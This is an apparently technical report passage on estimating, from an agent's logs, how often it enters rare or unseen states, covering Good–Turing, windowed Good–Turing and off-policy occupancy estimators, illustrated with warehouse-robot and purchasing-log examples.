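### Testing the simulated agent

Pal and Bhattacharya estimated their ratios from the first 80% of cases by completion date and tested the agent on the other 50,347. In states where the agent acts alone, it picks the activity that most often came next in the past, and its predicted accuracy is the share of the time that activity came next. For entropy limits from 1 to 3 bits, predicted and realised accuracy per step differ by 3.4 percentage points on average and by 4.0 at most. At 2 bits, predicted accuracy is 67.5% and realised accuracy is 63.7%.

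The prediction is 3.7 to 3.9 points too high in all three reported rows of results. With hundreds of thousands of test decisions, chance can hardly explain a gap this large. The process may have changed between the earlier and later cases. An auditor who uses this method should expect its predictions to be somewhat too high.

For whole cases, the errors go the other way. Pal and Bhattacharya call a case safely completed if every autonomous step matches the log, and they count every step handed to a person as correct. At 2 bits, they predict that 40.4% of cases will finish safely, and 49.6% do. That second figure matches the share of autonomous cases above only by coincidence. The prediction multiplies the probabilities for single steps as if successes were independent, but correct steps tend to occur together in routine cases. A person steps in 2.26 times per case on average. Although 42.3%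 of cases finish with no handover, only 16.1% finish with no handover and no mismatch.

We can learn little about rare steps from these results. At a threshold of 50, blind pairs make up 1.65% of the full log. If the agent got every one of them wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 1.65 points, less than half of the average prediction error. The agent probably gets most of them wrong, because in a state with at most 2 bits of entropy, the most common activity has a share of at least a quarter, so in any state where the agent acts alone it picks something seen at least 13 times. When a clerk did something unusual, such as blocking a payment, the agent would usually have chosen a routine step instead.

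The test also doesn't show where a mistake would lead, because after each choice, right or wrong, the agent continues from the next state in the recorded case. After a service entry sheet is recorded, the next activity is recording another one 85% of the time. An agent that knew only the current activity would score about 85% on these steps, but if it ran freely it would record service entry sheets forever.

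### What blind mass leaves out

A state-action pair that never appears in the log has N(s, a) = 0, so it adds nothing to blind mass. The 668 states and 42 activities allow 28,056 pairs, of which the log contains 3,262. Many of the others are presumably impossible or forbidden, but the log can't show which ones an agent might still try. Pal and Bhattacharya introduce blind mass to compare an agent's future behaviour with the log, but their estimate uses the log for both.

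The two-state robot shows how misleading this can be. A fault-free log of 100,000 steps has a blind mass of zero at every threshold up to 100,000. If the log contains one fault of 30 steps, blind mass at a threshold of 50 rises to 0.03%. By this measure, a log with some evidence about faults looks worse than one with none. Estimating the mass of unseen states requires other methods, which can also fail. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) notes that a small sample in which nothing occurs exactly once will wrongly appear complete.

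Some gaps come from how the company extracted the data, and redefining the states cannot fill them. According to ICPM (2019), the conference that hosted the challenge, the log leaves out the approval workflow for orders and invoices. These missing steps may partly explain why the most unpredictable state in the audit, at 3.07 bits, is a change of approval for a high-value item.

The threshold of 1,000 observations is also arbitrary. With N independent observations, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most √(0.25/N), or about 16 percentage points for 10 observations, 7 for 50, 3.5 for 200 and 1.6 for 1,000. *A Framework for Streaming Event-Log Prediction in Business Processes* (2024) uses a minimum of 10 visits on this same log. About 200 observations are often enough to find the usual next step, so the 12.53% of steps in pairs with fewer than 1,000 is less of a concern.

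For a rare and costly outcome, even 1,000 observations may be far too few. If none of them led to an improper payment, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its probability. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 observations with no improper payment. Steps from the same case are also not independent. One logistics order with hundreds of receipts can lift a pair over the threshold by itself, so the auditor should count the cases behind each pair as well as the steps. The threshold should depend on the cost of a mistake rather than be the same for every pair.

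Pal and Bhattacharya compute a version weighted by risk, which comes to 5.05% for the 668 states at a threshold of 1,000. The weight depends partly on whether the activity is an exception, such as a cancelled receipt, and partly on the logarithm of the money involved. Because of the logarithm, the money part of the weight is only twice as large for a step worth 1,000,000 as for a step worth 1,000. If the weight measured expected harm and the loss were proportional to the amount, that part would be a thousand times as large.

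### Continuous states

A sum of money, a robot's speed, and a robot's distance from a person can each take almost any value. An exact value may never recur, so counting exact states is useless. The simplest fix is to group values into bins, as the audit does with order values.

Wide bins hide differences. If one bin covers every distance to a worker below one metre, its count combines passing at 90 centimetres with touching the worker. Narrow bins separate the two but need much more data. Six measurements with ten bins each make a million combinations, so a log of 100,000 steps leaves at least 90% of them empty.

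Clustering reduces the number of bins by grouping those that behave alike. Duan, Ke and Wang (2018), in *State Aggregation Learning from Markov Transition Data*, let each state belong to several clusters, with probabilities that they estimate from the log:

P(s′ | s) = Σ P(k | s) P(s′ | k), with the sum over all clusters k

Binning is the special case in which each state belongs to one cluster with certainty. The method extracts the main patterns from the table of transition counts. It then uses "anchor states", which the agent can enter from only one cluster, to turn those patterns into probabilities. When applied to Manhattan taxi trips, it found ten anchor regions, including Times Square.

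The auditor has to choose the number of clusters, and each cluster needs an anchor state. The errors depend on the number of states, the number of clusters and the mixing time. Duan and colleagues' error bounds also assume that no state's long-run share is far below the average share. This excludes rarely visited states, which worry an auditor most. A rare hazard with unusual dynamics needs its own cluster, and a small set of clusters that fits most of the traffic may not include one.

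The other option is to fit a probability density to the visited states. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, use maximum likelihood: from a family of densities with m parameters, they choose the one with the highest average logarithm of the density at the observed states. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

total absolute error ≤ 6 √(12 m ln(2⌈Cn⌉ / δ) / n)

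where n is the number of samples and C depends on how large the parameters can be and how strongly the density reacts to them. The number of states does not appear in the bound, which is the method's main advantage over counting. In their grid-world experiments, counting did fairly well with 100 states but fell well behind with 1,000 and 10,000. Those experiments measured how well agents learned from demonstrations, not how accurately the method estimated rare states.

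The bound is weak for rare states. With 100 parameters, a million samples, C = 1 and 95% confidence, the total error is at most 0.87, so the estimated share of any one region can be off by up to half that, or 0.43. Guaranteeing that share to within 0.001 would take more than 300 billion samples. The proof also assumes that the samples are independent, which consecutive steps in a log are not, and that the family of densities contains the true one.

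A density fitted from the wrong family of distributions can give almost no probability to a hazard that appears in the log. Suppose a robot's speed is normally distributed around 1 metre per second with a standard deviation of 0.1, except that in one step in a thousand the robot runs away at 3 metres per second. A log of 100,000 steps contains about 100 such steps. The best-fitting single normal distribution has a mean of 1.002 and a standard deviation of 0.118, and it gives speeds above 2.5 a probability below 10⁻³⁵. The fast steps have little effect on the fit because they make up only a thousandth of the steps in the average log-likelihood that it maximises.

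More flexible families reduce this error. A normalizing flow transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one through a reversible function. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control* (2025) states that maximum likelihood converges to the true density as the data grow if the family can represent any distribution. Some flow-based models need a lot of computation because they solve a differential equation numerically for each sample. *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting* (2026) instead uses a single pass through a neural network to generate the future states that serve as training targets.

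A finite log contains few examples of a rare region, so even a flexible model has little data from which to learn the density there. Where there are no examples, the density it assigns depends on the chosen model family and the training method. If the auditor can define the hazard in advance, a direct count is a simple way to check the model. In the runaway robot example, counting the steps above 2.5 metres per second gives the correct share, about 0.001.

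## A slow-moving chain: estimating time in states the log never shows

An auditor can put an upper limit on the time an agent spends in a known state even if that state never appears in the log. But nobody can list every state of a real agent in advance, so the agent may also spend time in states the auditor never thought of. Statisticians can estimate the total time spent in those states without knowing what they are. The classical method works well if the steps are independent, but its estimates can be badly wrong for an agent that stays in each state for a while.

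### Missing mass

The missing mass of a log is the total occupancy of all states that never appear in it:

M = Σ d(s), with the sum over all states s that are absent from the log

M, the share of time the agent spends in states the log never shows, depends on the log as well as the agent, since two logs of the same robot usually miss different states. The shares counted from the log don't help estimate M, because they add up to one and leave nothing for the missing states.

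The usual estimate goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good, who worked on the problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*. The Good–Turing estimator is

M̂ = F₁ / n

where F₁ is the number of states that appear exactly once and n is the number of steps. Suppose a robot fetches ten orders, each from an independently chosen shelf, and the log reads A B A C D A B E A F. Shelves C, D, E and F appear once each, so the estimate is 4/10. About 40% of future orders should come from shelves that are not in the log.

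The formula relies on leave-one-out reasoning. The auditor wants to know how often a new order goes to an unlogged shelf, but has no new orders to check. So the auditor takes one order out of the log, treats it as new, and looks for its shelf among the other nine. The order for C counts as a discovery because C appears nowhere else in the log, while an order for A doesn't because three others remain. Repeating this for all ten orders gives the share of orders whose shelf appears only once, which is F₁/n.

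If the steps are independent, a removed order is a fair substitute for a new one. The only difference is that the auditor compares it with nine orders instead of ten, which makes the estimate too high by at most 1/n on average. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives a general error bound for leave-one-out estimates, which for missing mass limits the mean squared error to 3.5/n, however many states there are. With 100,000 independent steps, the typical error is therefore at most 0.006.

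### Why Good–Turing fails for a slow chain

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) use a "sticky" chain in *Just Wing It* to show what happens when steps are not independent. Like the two-state robot, the agent draws its next state from the long-run shares with probability p at each step and otherwise stays where it is.

With a million equally likely states, p = 0.01 and a log of 10,000 steps, the agent makes about 100 draws, nearly all of different states, so the log contains about 100 states and the missing mass is about 0.9999. A state appears exactly once only if the agent arrives and then leaves at the next step. The chance of this at any step is 0.01 × 0.01, so the log contains about one such state on average, and Good–Turing gives an estimate of about 0.0001. More than a third of logs contain no such state, and the estimate is then zero. A longer log doesn't help, because the average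 estimate is about 10,000 times too low at any length.

The steps just before and after the removed step are usually in the same state as it, so the removed step is no longer a fair substitute for a new one. Even a state that the agent has visited only once therefore looks familiar. Blind mass has the same weakness. One visit lasts 100 steps on average here, so blind mass at a threshold of 10 is only about 0.4%.

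### Leaving out a window

Pananjady and colleagues' remedy is to remove the neighbouring steps as well. They call the method WingIt, for Windowed Good–Turing:

1. Choose a window length τ.
2. For each step in the log, set aside that step and every step fewer than τ steps before or after it.
3. Check whether the state at that step occurs anywhere in the rest of the log.
4. Report the share of steps whose state does not.

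With τ = 1 this is the Good–Turing estimator. Suppose a state occurs only in steps 500 to 620 and the window is 100. At step 510 the auditor sets aside steps 411 to 609, but the state still occurs at step 610, so step 510 does not count. Only the 79 steps in the middle of the visit count. With a window of 121 or more, all 121 steps count. A program needs only the first and last position of each state, so its running time is proportional to the log's length.

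For the sticky chain with a million states, the average estimate depends heavily on the window:

| Window | Average estimate (true missing mass 0.9999) |
|---|---|
| 1 (Good–Turing) | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.9998 |

The steps outside the window have to be nearly independent of the step being checked, so the right window length depends on the mixing time T. A window of about T × ln(n/T) is enough. This chain has a mixing time of 138 steps, the same as the two-state robot's, so its window should be about 590 steps.

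The table makes long windows look more accurate than they are. A window as long as the log leaves nothing to compare with, so the estimate is always 1, which is almost right here only by coincidence. A chain with 100 equally likely states is a better test. With the same p and the same log length, its missing mass averages 36%. WingIt with a window of 590 gives 40% on average, and Good–Turing gives 0.004%. The WingIt estimate is somewhat too high because setting aside more than a thousand steps also removes some return visits to the same state.

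### Tuning the window from the log

An auditor rarely knows the mixing time, so Pananjady and colleagues suggest choosing the window from the data. The auditor cuts the log into thirds and finds the share of steps in the last third whose states do not appear in the first. Because the middle third separates the two, this share directly estimates what the first third misses. The auditor then applies WingIt to the first third with windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and takes the smallest window for which the squared difference between the WingIt estimate and the direct one is at most τ/(n/3). If no window passes, the auditor uses a window of n/6.

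For the sticky chain with a million states, this tuning usually selects a window of 256. The resulting estimate averages about 0.86 on the full log, which is far better than Good–Turing but still well below the true 0.9999. The proof of WingIt's accuracy applies only if the auditor chose the window without looking at the data, so it doesn't cover the tuned version.

A more serious problem arises when the log contains no information about the slow part of the chain. In a fault-free log of the two-state robot, every state in the last third also appears in the first third, so the procedure selects a window of 1 and the estimate is zero. The result gives no sign that the window might be too short.

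### Accuracy in theory and in tests

With a long enough window, Pananjady and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most a constant times τ/n. For the window given by the rule above, this is of order

(T/n) × ln(n/T)

The bound does not depend on the number of states, so it holds even if there are far more states than steps. Earlier work showed that no estimator can do better than order T/n for every chain with mixing time up to T, so at best a future method could remove the logarithm.

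In simulations with independent steps, Good–Turing did best, and longer windows were only slightly worse. On a chain that stayed in the same state half of the time, Good–Turing's error did not shrink as the log grew. Nor did the error shrink with a window of 4, but it did with windows of 8 or more. Among powers of two, the best windows were 4, 16 and 64 for chains that stayed in the same state with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. The tuned window came close to the best one, except on the chain with probability 0.9, where it needed much longer logs.

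Pananjady and colleagues also tested WingIt on *A Tale of Two Cities*, with each word as a state. The novel has 136,092 words, 10,542 of them distinct, and they treated the word frequencies in the whole book as the true shares. The average missing mass of a passage fell from about 0.45 for 600 words to about 0.1 for 19,200. WingIt was fairly accurate even though English text is not a Markov chain. But its errors were similar for all the windows they tried, so the test is little help in choosing one. A log of a robot that spends minutes at a time in one aisle is more like the sticky chain than a novel.

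### Will the next step be new?

Missing mass differs from the probability that the agent's next step takes it to a new state. In the sticky chain with a million states, that probability is only about 1%, because the agent usually stays where it is. But after an hour at one step per second, the agent will almost certainly be in a state not in the log.

Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026), in *Next-token functional estimation*, estimate the probability that the next step lands in a state the log doesn't show, which they call the surprise probability. For each logged step, their method leaves out a window of steps after it but keeps the steps before it. This matches the end of a log, where the next step has a recorded past but no recorded future. In the sticky chain, the method counts the steps at which the agent arrives in a new state, and its estimate of about one in a hundred is correct.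 Good–Turing's 0.0001 is also a hundred times too low as an estimate of the surprise probability.

In the simulations on slow chains, Good–Turing did poorly, and so did older estimators that add a constant to every state's count. Choosing too long a window did little harm, and on the sticky chain a window of ten times the mixing time worked best.

The same approach works for numerical states that never repeat exactly. The auditor asks whether the next value will be more than a chosen distance from every logged value, rather than whether it will be new. For example, from a log of a robot's speed, the auditor could estimate the chance that the next reading differs by more than 0.2 metres per second from all earlier ones, without sorting speeds into bins. The guarantee covers states that consist of a single number.

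### States seen a few times

A state that appears once or twice is hardly better understood than one that never appears. WingIt can also estimate the small-count mass, the total occupancy of all states that appear at most k times. In the third step of the procedure, the auditor counts a step if its state occurs at most k times in the rest of the log. With k = 1 and a window of 1, the orders for B count as well, so the estimate for the ten orders is 60%. The shelves that appear once make up only 40% of the log. The small-count mass is larger because it includes shelves that are not in the log, which blind mass leaves out.

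The bound on the mean squared error grows in proportion to k + 1. In a slow chain, one long visit can also put a state's count far above the limit, so the counts need careful reading.

In *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency*, Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2025) estimate, for each count k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the total occupancy of all states seen exactly k times. For independent steps, the Good–Turing estimate of this total is (k + 1) × F₍k+1₎ / n, where F₍k+1₎ is the number of states seen k + 1 times. For the ten orders, it gives the four shelves seen once a combined 20%, or 5% each. That is plausible, because a shelf that appears once in ten orders may well be rarer than one in ten. But it gives B, which was seen twice, 0%, because no shelf appears three times.

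WingIt becomes erratic at higher counts, while the plain share of the log becomes reliable. The 2025 method therefore uses WingIt for states with low counts and plain shares for the rest, then rescales the totals so they add up to one. In a log of 100,000 steps, it switches at 46 appearances. Dividing each count's total equally among the states with that count gives an occupancy for every logged state.

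The method also works for some processes in which the log gives only a partial reading of a hidden state, such as a robot whose log omits brake temperature. But its bound on the total error is weak. It is of order √(τ ln n) / n^(1/6), which is about 0.5 for 100,000 independent steps, ignoring constants. For a chain with a mixing time of 100, the bound is above 1 and so guarantees nothing.

### How small a share an audit can detect

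For a log of n = 100,000 steps from an agent with a mixing time of T = 100, the square root of T/n is about 0.03, and the logarithmic factor raises the typical error to about 0.08. These figures leave out constants. *Next-token functional estimation* gives a bound for the surprise probability that includes them, and it comes to 0.41.

The same paper also proves that for every estimator of the surprise probability, some chain with a mixing time of at most T gives a mean squared error of at least T/(1024n). In this example, that bound corresponds to a typical error of 0.001, a thousand times the one-in-a-million share of steps in which the parcel robot hits a worker. Lowering the bound on the typical error to one in a million would take about 98 billion steps, or 3,100 years at one step per second.

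These are worst cases, and the error is smaller for an agent that spends little time in rarely seen states. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* gives a bound on WingIt's error that shrinks as the agent spends less time in those states, except for one term of order τ/n. With the window that this bound requires, about 2,300 steps here, that term alone is 0.023.

A small absolute error may also mean very little. Favaro and Naulet point out that an estimator that always returns zero looks accurate by this standard, because the missing mass approaches zero as the log grows. They measure the error relative to the true missing mass instead, and prove that no estimator can keep it small for all distributions, even with independent steps. Suppose two agents differ only in how often they are in a hazard, which takes up one step in 100,000 for the first and one in 10 million for the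 second. If each log has 10,000 independent steps, the hazard is absent from over 90% of the first agent's logs and nearly all of the second's. The auditor can't tell these logs apart, although the hazard contributes a hundred times as much missing mass for the first agent. Favaro and Naulet show that relative accuracy is possible if the frequencies of rare states follow a sufficiently regular pattern, but a single unusual hazard need not fit such a pattern.

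Good–Turing and WingIt work best when an agent has many moderately rare states, such as shelves in a large warehouse. Some of these states appear on only one occasion, and their number indicates how many others the log missed. A single rare fault gives no such indication, so when the log contains no faults, both methods estimate a missing mass of zero for the two-state robot and its slow-recovering twin. The true values are 0.1% and 9%, respectively. This doesn't contradict WingIt's guarantee, which allows a large error when mixing is as slow as the twin's, at about 11,700 steps.

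### From unseen time to unseen harm

Missing mass measures how much of its time the agent spends in states absent from the log, but not how harmful those states are. Unseen states that take up 30% of the agent's time may all be harmless shelf positions, while those that take up 0.0001% may all be collisions. If the auditor knows only the maximum harm a step can cause, the average unseen harm per step could be anything from zero to that maximum times the missing mass.

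This upper limit is usually too high to be useful. Suppose a log of 100,000 independent steps contains ten states, each recorded many times. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero, and the upper end of Favaro and Naulet's 95% confidence interval is about 0.002. If a step can cost up to $1,000,000, the expected harm from unseen states could be as much as $2,000 per step. For the parcel robot, the true expected harm from all states was $1.025.

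The auditor can focus on a dangerous region, such as all states in which the robot is within half a metre of a person. Feldman and colleagues estimate the missing mass in such a region by counting the states in it that appear exactly once and dividing by the total number of steps. If the state includes the robot's location and 40 such states appear once each in 100,000 steps, the estimate is 0.0004. The method works only if the region contains many different states, including some the robot has already visited. If the log has no step in the region, the estimate is zero, however dangerous the region is. The guarantee also assumes that steps are independent.

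Choosing the region after reading the log can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the auditor notices that some states appear only once and makes those states the region. The log contains every state in that region, so no mass is missing, but the method counts each state as evidence of missing mass. With n independent draws from n equally likely states, it would report about 37% when the true answer is zero. Feldman and colleagues show that restricting the choice limits the error. If the auditor picks from a list of L regions written beforehand, the bound on the mean squared error is of order (ln L + 1)/n, so the bound for a list of 1,000 regions is about eight times the bound for a single fixed region. An auditor should therefore write down the dangerous regions before opening the log.

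## Two policies, one log: estimating visits for a policy that did not write the log

So far, the log has always come from the policy under audit. Before an operator releases a new version of its agent, the auditor usually has only the old version's log. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) points out that in fields such as medicine, trying out the new version first is usually expensive, risky or even unethical.

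The auditor has to estimate how much time the new version of the agent (the target policy) would spend in each state, using a log that the old version (the logging policy) produced. The old log is still useful because both versions act in the same environment. For example, a robot's wheels slip on wet concrete whichever version is driving. The two versions differ only in how they choose actions.

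### Weighting whole trajectories

The most direct method is importance sampling, which draws cases from one distribution and weights them so that they estimate an average under another. Here the cases are trajectories, and each one gets the weight

W = Π π(a_t | s_t) / μ(a_t | s_t), with the product over all steps of the trajectory

where π is the target policy and μ the logging policy. The environment's own probabilities cancel because they are the same for both. To estimate the share of time in a state, the auditor multiplies each trajectory's share by its weight and averages the results. If the log contains every choice that the target policy can make, the estimate is right on average.

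The problem with importance weighting is its variance. The weights average 1, so their second moment (the average of their squares) measures how widely they spread. If the action ratios at different steps are independent, their second moments multiply. A second moment of 1.2 per step therefore grows to 1.2^100, or about 83 million, over 100 steps. Dividing the number of trajectories by this figure gives the effective sample size, which is only about 0.01 for a million trajectories.

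Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, use an agent that moves around a ring of states. The logging policy moves clockwise with probability ρ and the target policy does so with probability 1 − ρ. The second moment per step is

(ρ³ + (1 − ρ)³) / (ρ (1 − ρ))

which equals 1.2 when ρ is about 0.609. Two policies that go clockwise 61% and 39% of the time are therefore different enough to cause this problem. After 100 steps, a typical trajectory has a weight of about 0.00006, and only about one in a hundred has a weight above 1.

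Two common refinements help a little. The auditor can weight each step only by the choices made up to that step, which lowers the variance without changing the average. Dividing by the sum of the weights often lowers the variance further but adds some bias. Liu and colleagues show that, for the ring, the error still grows exponentially with trajectory length when the auditor divides by the sum.

In the ring, both policies spend the same share of time in every state, so the unweighted counts from the log are already a good estimate for the target policy. Weighting the trajectories makes that estimate useless.

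### Weighting single steps

The alternative is to weight each logged step by its density ratio, the target policy's occupancy of a state-action pair divided by that pair's share of the log. The ratio for a pair is the ratio for the state multiplied by the ratio for the action:

w(s, a) = w(s) × π(a | s) / μ(a | s), with w(s) = d_π(s) / d_μ(s)

The average of w(s, a) × c(s, a) over the log then estimates the target policy's expected harm per step. As with average reward, setting c to 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere gives that state's occupancy. The weights no longer depend on trajectory length.

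Suppose a robot is either in an empty aisle (A) or at a crossing that people also use (B), and at each step it either stays or moves to the other place. The old version moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and leaves B with probability 0.9, so it spends 10% of its time in B. The new version acts the same way in A, but it hesitates near people and leaves B with probability only 0.1, so it spends 50% of its time there. The ratio of new to old time share is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B.

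The auditor doesn't know the 50% in advance, but can find the ratios from the log and the two policies. The flow equation must hold for the reweighted log, so the weighted arrivals in B have to equal the weighted visits to B. In the log, 9% of steps go from A to B and 1% stay in B. The action ratio is 1 for the first group and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the second, which gives

0.09 × w(A) × 1 + 0.01 × w(B) × 9 = 0.1 × w(B)

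and therefore w(B) = 9 × w(A). The weights also have to average 1 over the log, so 0.9 × w(A) + 0.1 × w(B) = 1. The solution is 0.556 and 5. The equation for A confirms it: 0.81 × 0.556 + 0.09 × 5 × 0.111 = 0.5, which equals 0.9 × 0.556.

The ratios for pairs are more uneven than those for states:

| State and action | Share of the log | Share under the target policy | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
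| A, stay | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.556 |
| A, move to B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.556 |
| B, leave | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.556 |
| B, stay | 0.01 | 0.45 | 45 |

One percent of the log has to represent 45% of the new version's time. The average squared ratio is 20.6 (subtracting one gives the chi-squared divergence between the two policies), so 100,000 independent steps would have an effective sample size of about 4,900. This loss is substantial, but it does not depend on trajectory length.

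The advantage of density ratios depends on the Markov assumption. They fail if the recorded state leaves out something important, whereas trajectory weights still work because they account for every earlier choice. In the purchasing log, legitimate and improper payments share a state, so a density ratio gives both the same weight even if the new version makes far more improper ones. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that when the state has to be the entire history, every estimator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

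### Balancing arrivals and visits

With two states, the auditor can solve the balance equations by hand. For larger problems, Liu and colleagues write them as a single condition:

average over logged transitions of [w(s) π(a | s) / μ(a | s) − w(s′)] × f(s′) = 0, for every function f

Here each transition goes from s to s′ by action a. If f is 1 in state B and 0 elsewhere, this is the equation for B above. With a short list of states, the auditor can go through them one by one. With continuous states, two logged transitions rarely end in exactly the same place, so there is nothing to average for a single s′. The method therefore looks for the ratios whose worst violation is smallest:

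minimise over w the maximum over f of (average of [w(s) π(a | s) / μ(a | s) − w(s′)] × f(s′))²

This is the minimax condition. Rescaling w to average 1 rules out the useless solution in which all ratios are zero. The test functions f can come from a neural network or from a family defined by a kernel, a formula for how similar two states are. With a kernel, the maximum has a closed form. For every pair of logged transitions, the auditor multiplies their two violations together and by the similarity of their end states, then averages the products.

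The choice of test functions matters for rare hazards. With unlimited data, the worst violation is an upper bound on the error in every state's occupancy, but only if the test functions include a particular function for each state. For a hazard, this function gives the extra time the target policy would spend in the hazard after starting from a given state, compared with its long-run average. Liu and colleagues set the kernel's width to the median distance between data points in their experiments with continuous states. A hazard that covers a much smaller region may hardly affect the measured violation, so a small violation does not guarantee that the hazard's estimated occupancy is right.

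The minimax method applies directly to the long-run average, and adding a term for starting states extends it to discounted occupancy. The method requires the logging policy's action probabilities and a log that includes every state.

### Working forward one step at a time

For agents that work in episodes, Xie and colleagues estimate the target policy's state shares separately for each time step. Their method, marginalized importance sampling, starts from the counted shares at the first step, which are the same for both policies. It then estimates the target policy's transitions between each step and the next from the weighted counts:

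P̂(s′ | s) = (1 / N(s)) Σ π(a | s) / μ(a | s), with the sum over logged transitions from s to s′ at that step

Multiplying the current shares by these probabilities gives the shares at the next step.

Suppose the log has 1,000 episodes of the robot, all starting in A. At the second step, 100 of them are in B. From there, 90 leave, each with a weight of 1/9, and 10 stay, each with a weight of 9. The estimated probability of staying is 10 × 9/100 = 0.9, which is correct for the new version. The new version's share of episodes in B is 10% at the second step and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% at the third, while the old version's share stays at 10%. Over an episode of ten steps, the new version spends 28% of its time in B, far less than the 50% it spends there in the long run.

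Xie and colleagues prove that the error grows polynomially with the length of an episode. Applied to a state's share of the time, their bound on the mean squared error is

4 × H × (largest state ratio) × (largest action ratio) / n

for n episodes of H steps. With 100 steps, ratios of 5 and 9, and a million episodes, the typical error is at most 0.13. The bound is cautious, but trajectory weights have no comparable guarantee.

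It also applies only if n is more than 16 × ln(n) divided by the smallest share that any state has at any step of the log. For a state with a share of one in a million, such as the parcel robot's collisions, this requires over 300 million episodes. If no episode is in a given state at a given step, the method sets that state's ratio to zero, and the error carries over to all later steps. Xie and colleagues note that such a gap is extremely unlikely when their condition holds, but it is normal in an audit of a rare hazard.

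### Doing without the logging policy

Operators do not always record action probabilities, and a log may combine runs from several versions of an agent. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) estimates the density ratios even when the policies that chose the logged actions are unknown. The name stands for "dual stationary distribution correction estimation", and later methods in the DICE family use the same approach.

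The derivation starts from a fact about parabolas. For numbers m > 0 and n ≥ 0, the expression ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. If m is a pair's share of the log and n its share under the target policy, the best x is the density ratio. For staying in B, m = 0.01 and n = 0.45 give 45. Adding up the expression over all pairs gives an objective for a whole function x(s, a):

½ × (average of x² over the log) − (average of x under the target policy)

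The auditor can compute the first average but not the second, because nobody has recorded the target policy's visits. DualDICE removes this obstacle by rewriting x in terms of another function ν:

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ × (expected value of ν(s′, a′))

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the target policy's choice there. If ν_t is the expected value of ν at step t under the target policy, the discounted average of x is

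(1 − γ) [(ν₀ − γν₁) + γ(ν₁ − γν₂) + γ²(ν₂ − γν₃) + …] = (1 − γ) ν₀

Everything cancels except the first term, which depends only on the starting state and the target policy's first action. The objective becomes

½ × (average over the log of [ν(s, a) − γ × expected ν(s′, a′)]²) − (1 − γ) × (average of ν(s₀, a₀))

and at its minimum the part in square brackets is the density ratio. The logging policy appears nowhere. It affects the result only through the share of the log that each pair takes up, and the data already contain those shares. To get a′, the auditor runs the target policy's software on a recorded state, without moving the robot.

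One difficulty remains if the environment is random. The objective squares an expectation over next states, but the log often contains only one next state for each pair, and squaring a single sample gives too large a result on average. Nachum and colleagues use the identity ½x² = max over ζ of (ζx − ½ζ²), where the maximum is at ζ = x. The method then trains two functions, choosing ν to minimise

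average over the log of [(ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′)) × ζ(s, a) − ½ζ(s, a)²] − (1 − γ) × (average of ν(s₀, a₀))

and ζ to maximise it. At the solution, ζ is the density ratio.

DualDICE needs γ below 1, because otherwise ν may have no finite value. For a robot that starts in A, the new version's discounted share of time in B is 32% with γ = 0.9 and 48% with γ = 0.99, compared with a long-run share of 50%.

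### Estimating the transitions directly

The simplest method ignores ratios. The auditor estimates how the environment responds to each action,

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

and averages these estimates using the target policy's action probabilities. Solving the flow equation with the result gives the long-run shares. The auditor can also start from the initial state and propagate the shares forward to get the per-episode or discounted version. In the robot's log, staying in B always leads to B and leaving always leads to A, so this plug-in method gives 50% at once.

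The plug-in estimate doesn't need the logging policy either. Replacing μ(a | s) in the balance equations with the counted frequency N(s, a)/N(s) gives the plug-in equations, provided that the log contains every action the target policy can take. The ratio methods are more useful when there are too many actions to count. Xie and colleagues designed theirs for a small number of states with a very large or continuous set of actions, where most state-action pairs have too few observations for a reliable P̂.

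All the methods assume that the auditor can run the target policy or knows its action probabilities. They differ in the other information they need:

| Method | Logging policy's action probabilities | Other requirements | Version of occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory weights | Needed | Complete, short trajectories | Per-episode |
| Minimax condition | Needed | Starting states, for the discounted version | Long-run, discounted |
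| Marginalized importance sampling | Needed | Many episodes, few states | Per-episode |
| DualDICE | Not needed | Starting states | Discounted |
| Plug-in transitions | Not needed | Enough observations of every relevant pair | All three |

### What the experiments tested

The founding papers mostly tested how well these methods estimate average reward. Liu and colleagues used a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid with 2,000 states, a pendulum the agent must keep upright, and a traffic-light simulator. In the taxi task, the target policy had trained for 1,000 rounds, and the logging policy was a mixture of the target policy and a version saved after 950 rounds. The minimax method beat the trajectory-weighting methods and a plug-in model, and did almost as well as averaging fresh runs of the target policy. Longer trajectories improved its estimates but worsened those of the trajectory-weighting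 methods.

Liu and colleagues also compared the estimated and true occupancies of the taxi's states, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. The two agreed well, but the summary measure adds up errors over all states, so a large relative error in a rarely visited state would barely change it.

Xie and colleagues compared methods on small artificial problems. In two of them, the logging policy chose evenly between two actions, and the target policy chose them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The second moment of the importance weight is 1.36 per step, which multiplies to about 4.8 million over a 50-step episode. When the agent could see its state, marginalized importance sampling matched the plug-in method. When the agent could recognise only one state, which it visited every other step, marginalized importance sampling used that state and the stretches between visits, and did better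 than trajectory weights.

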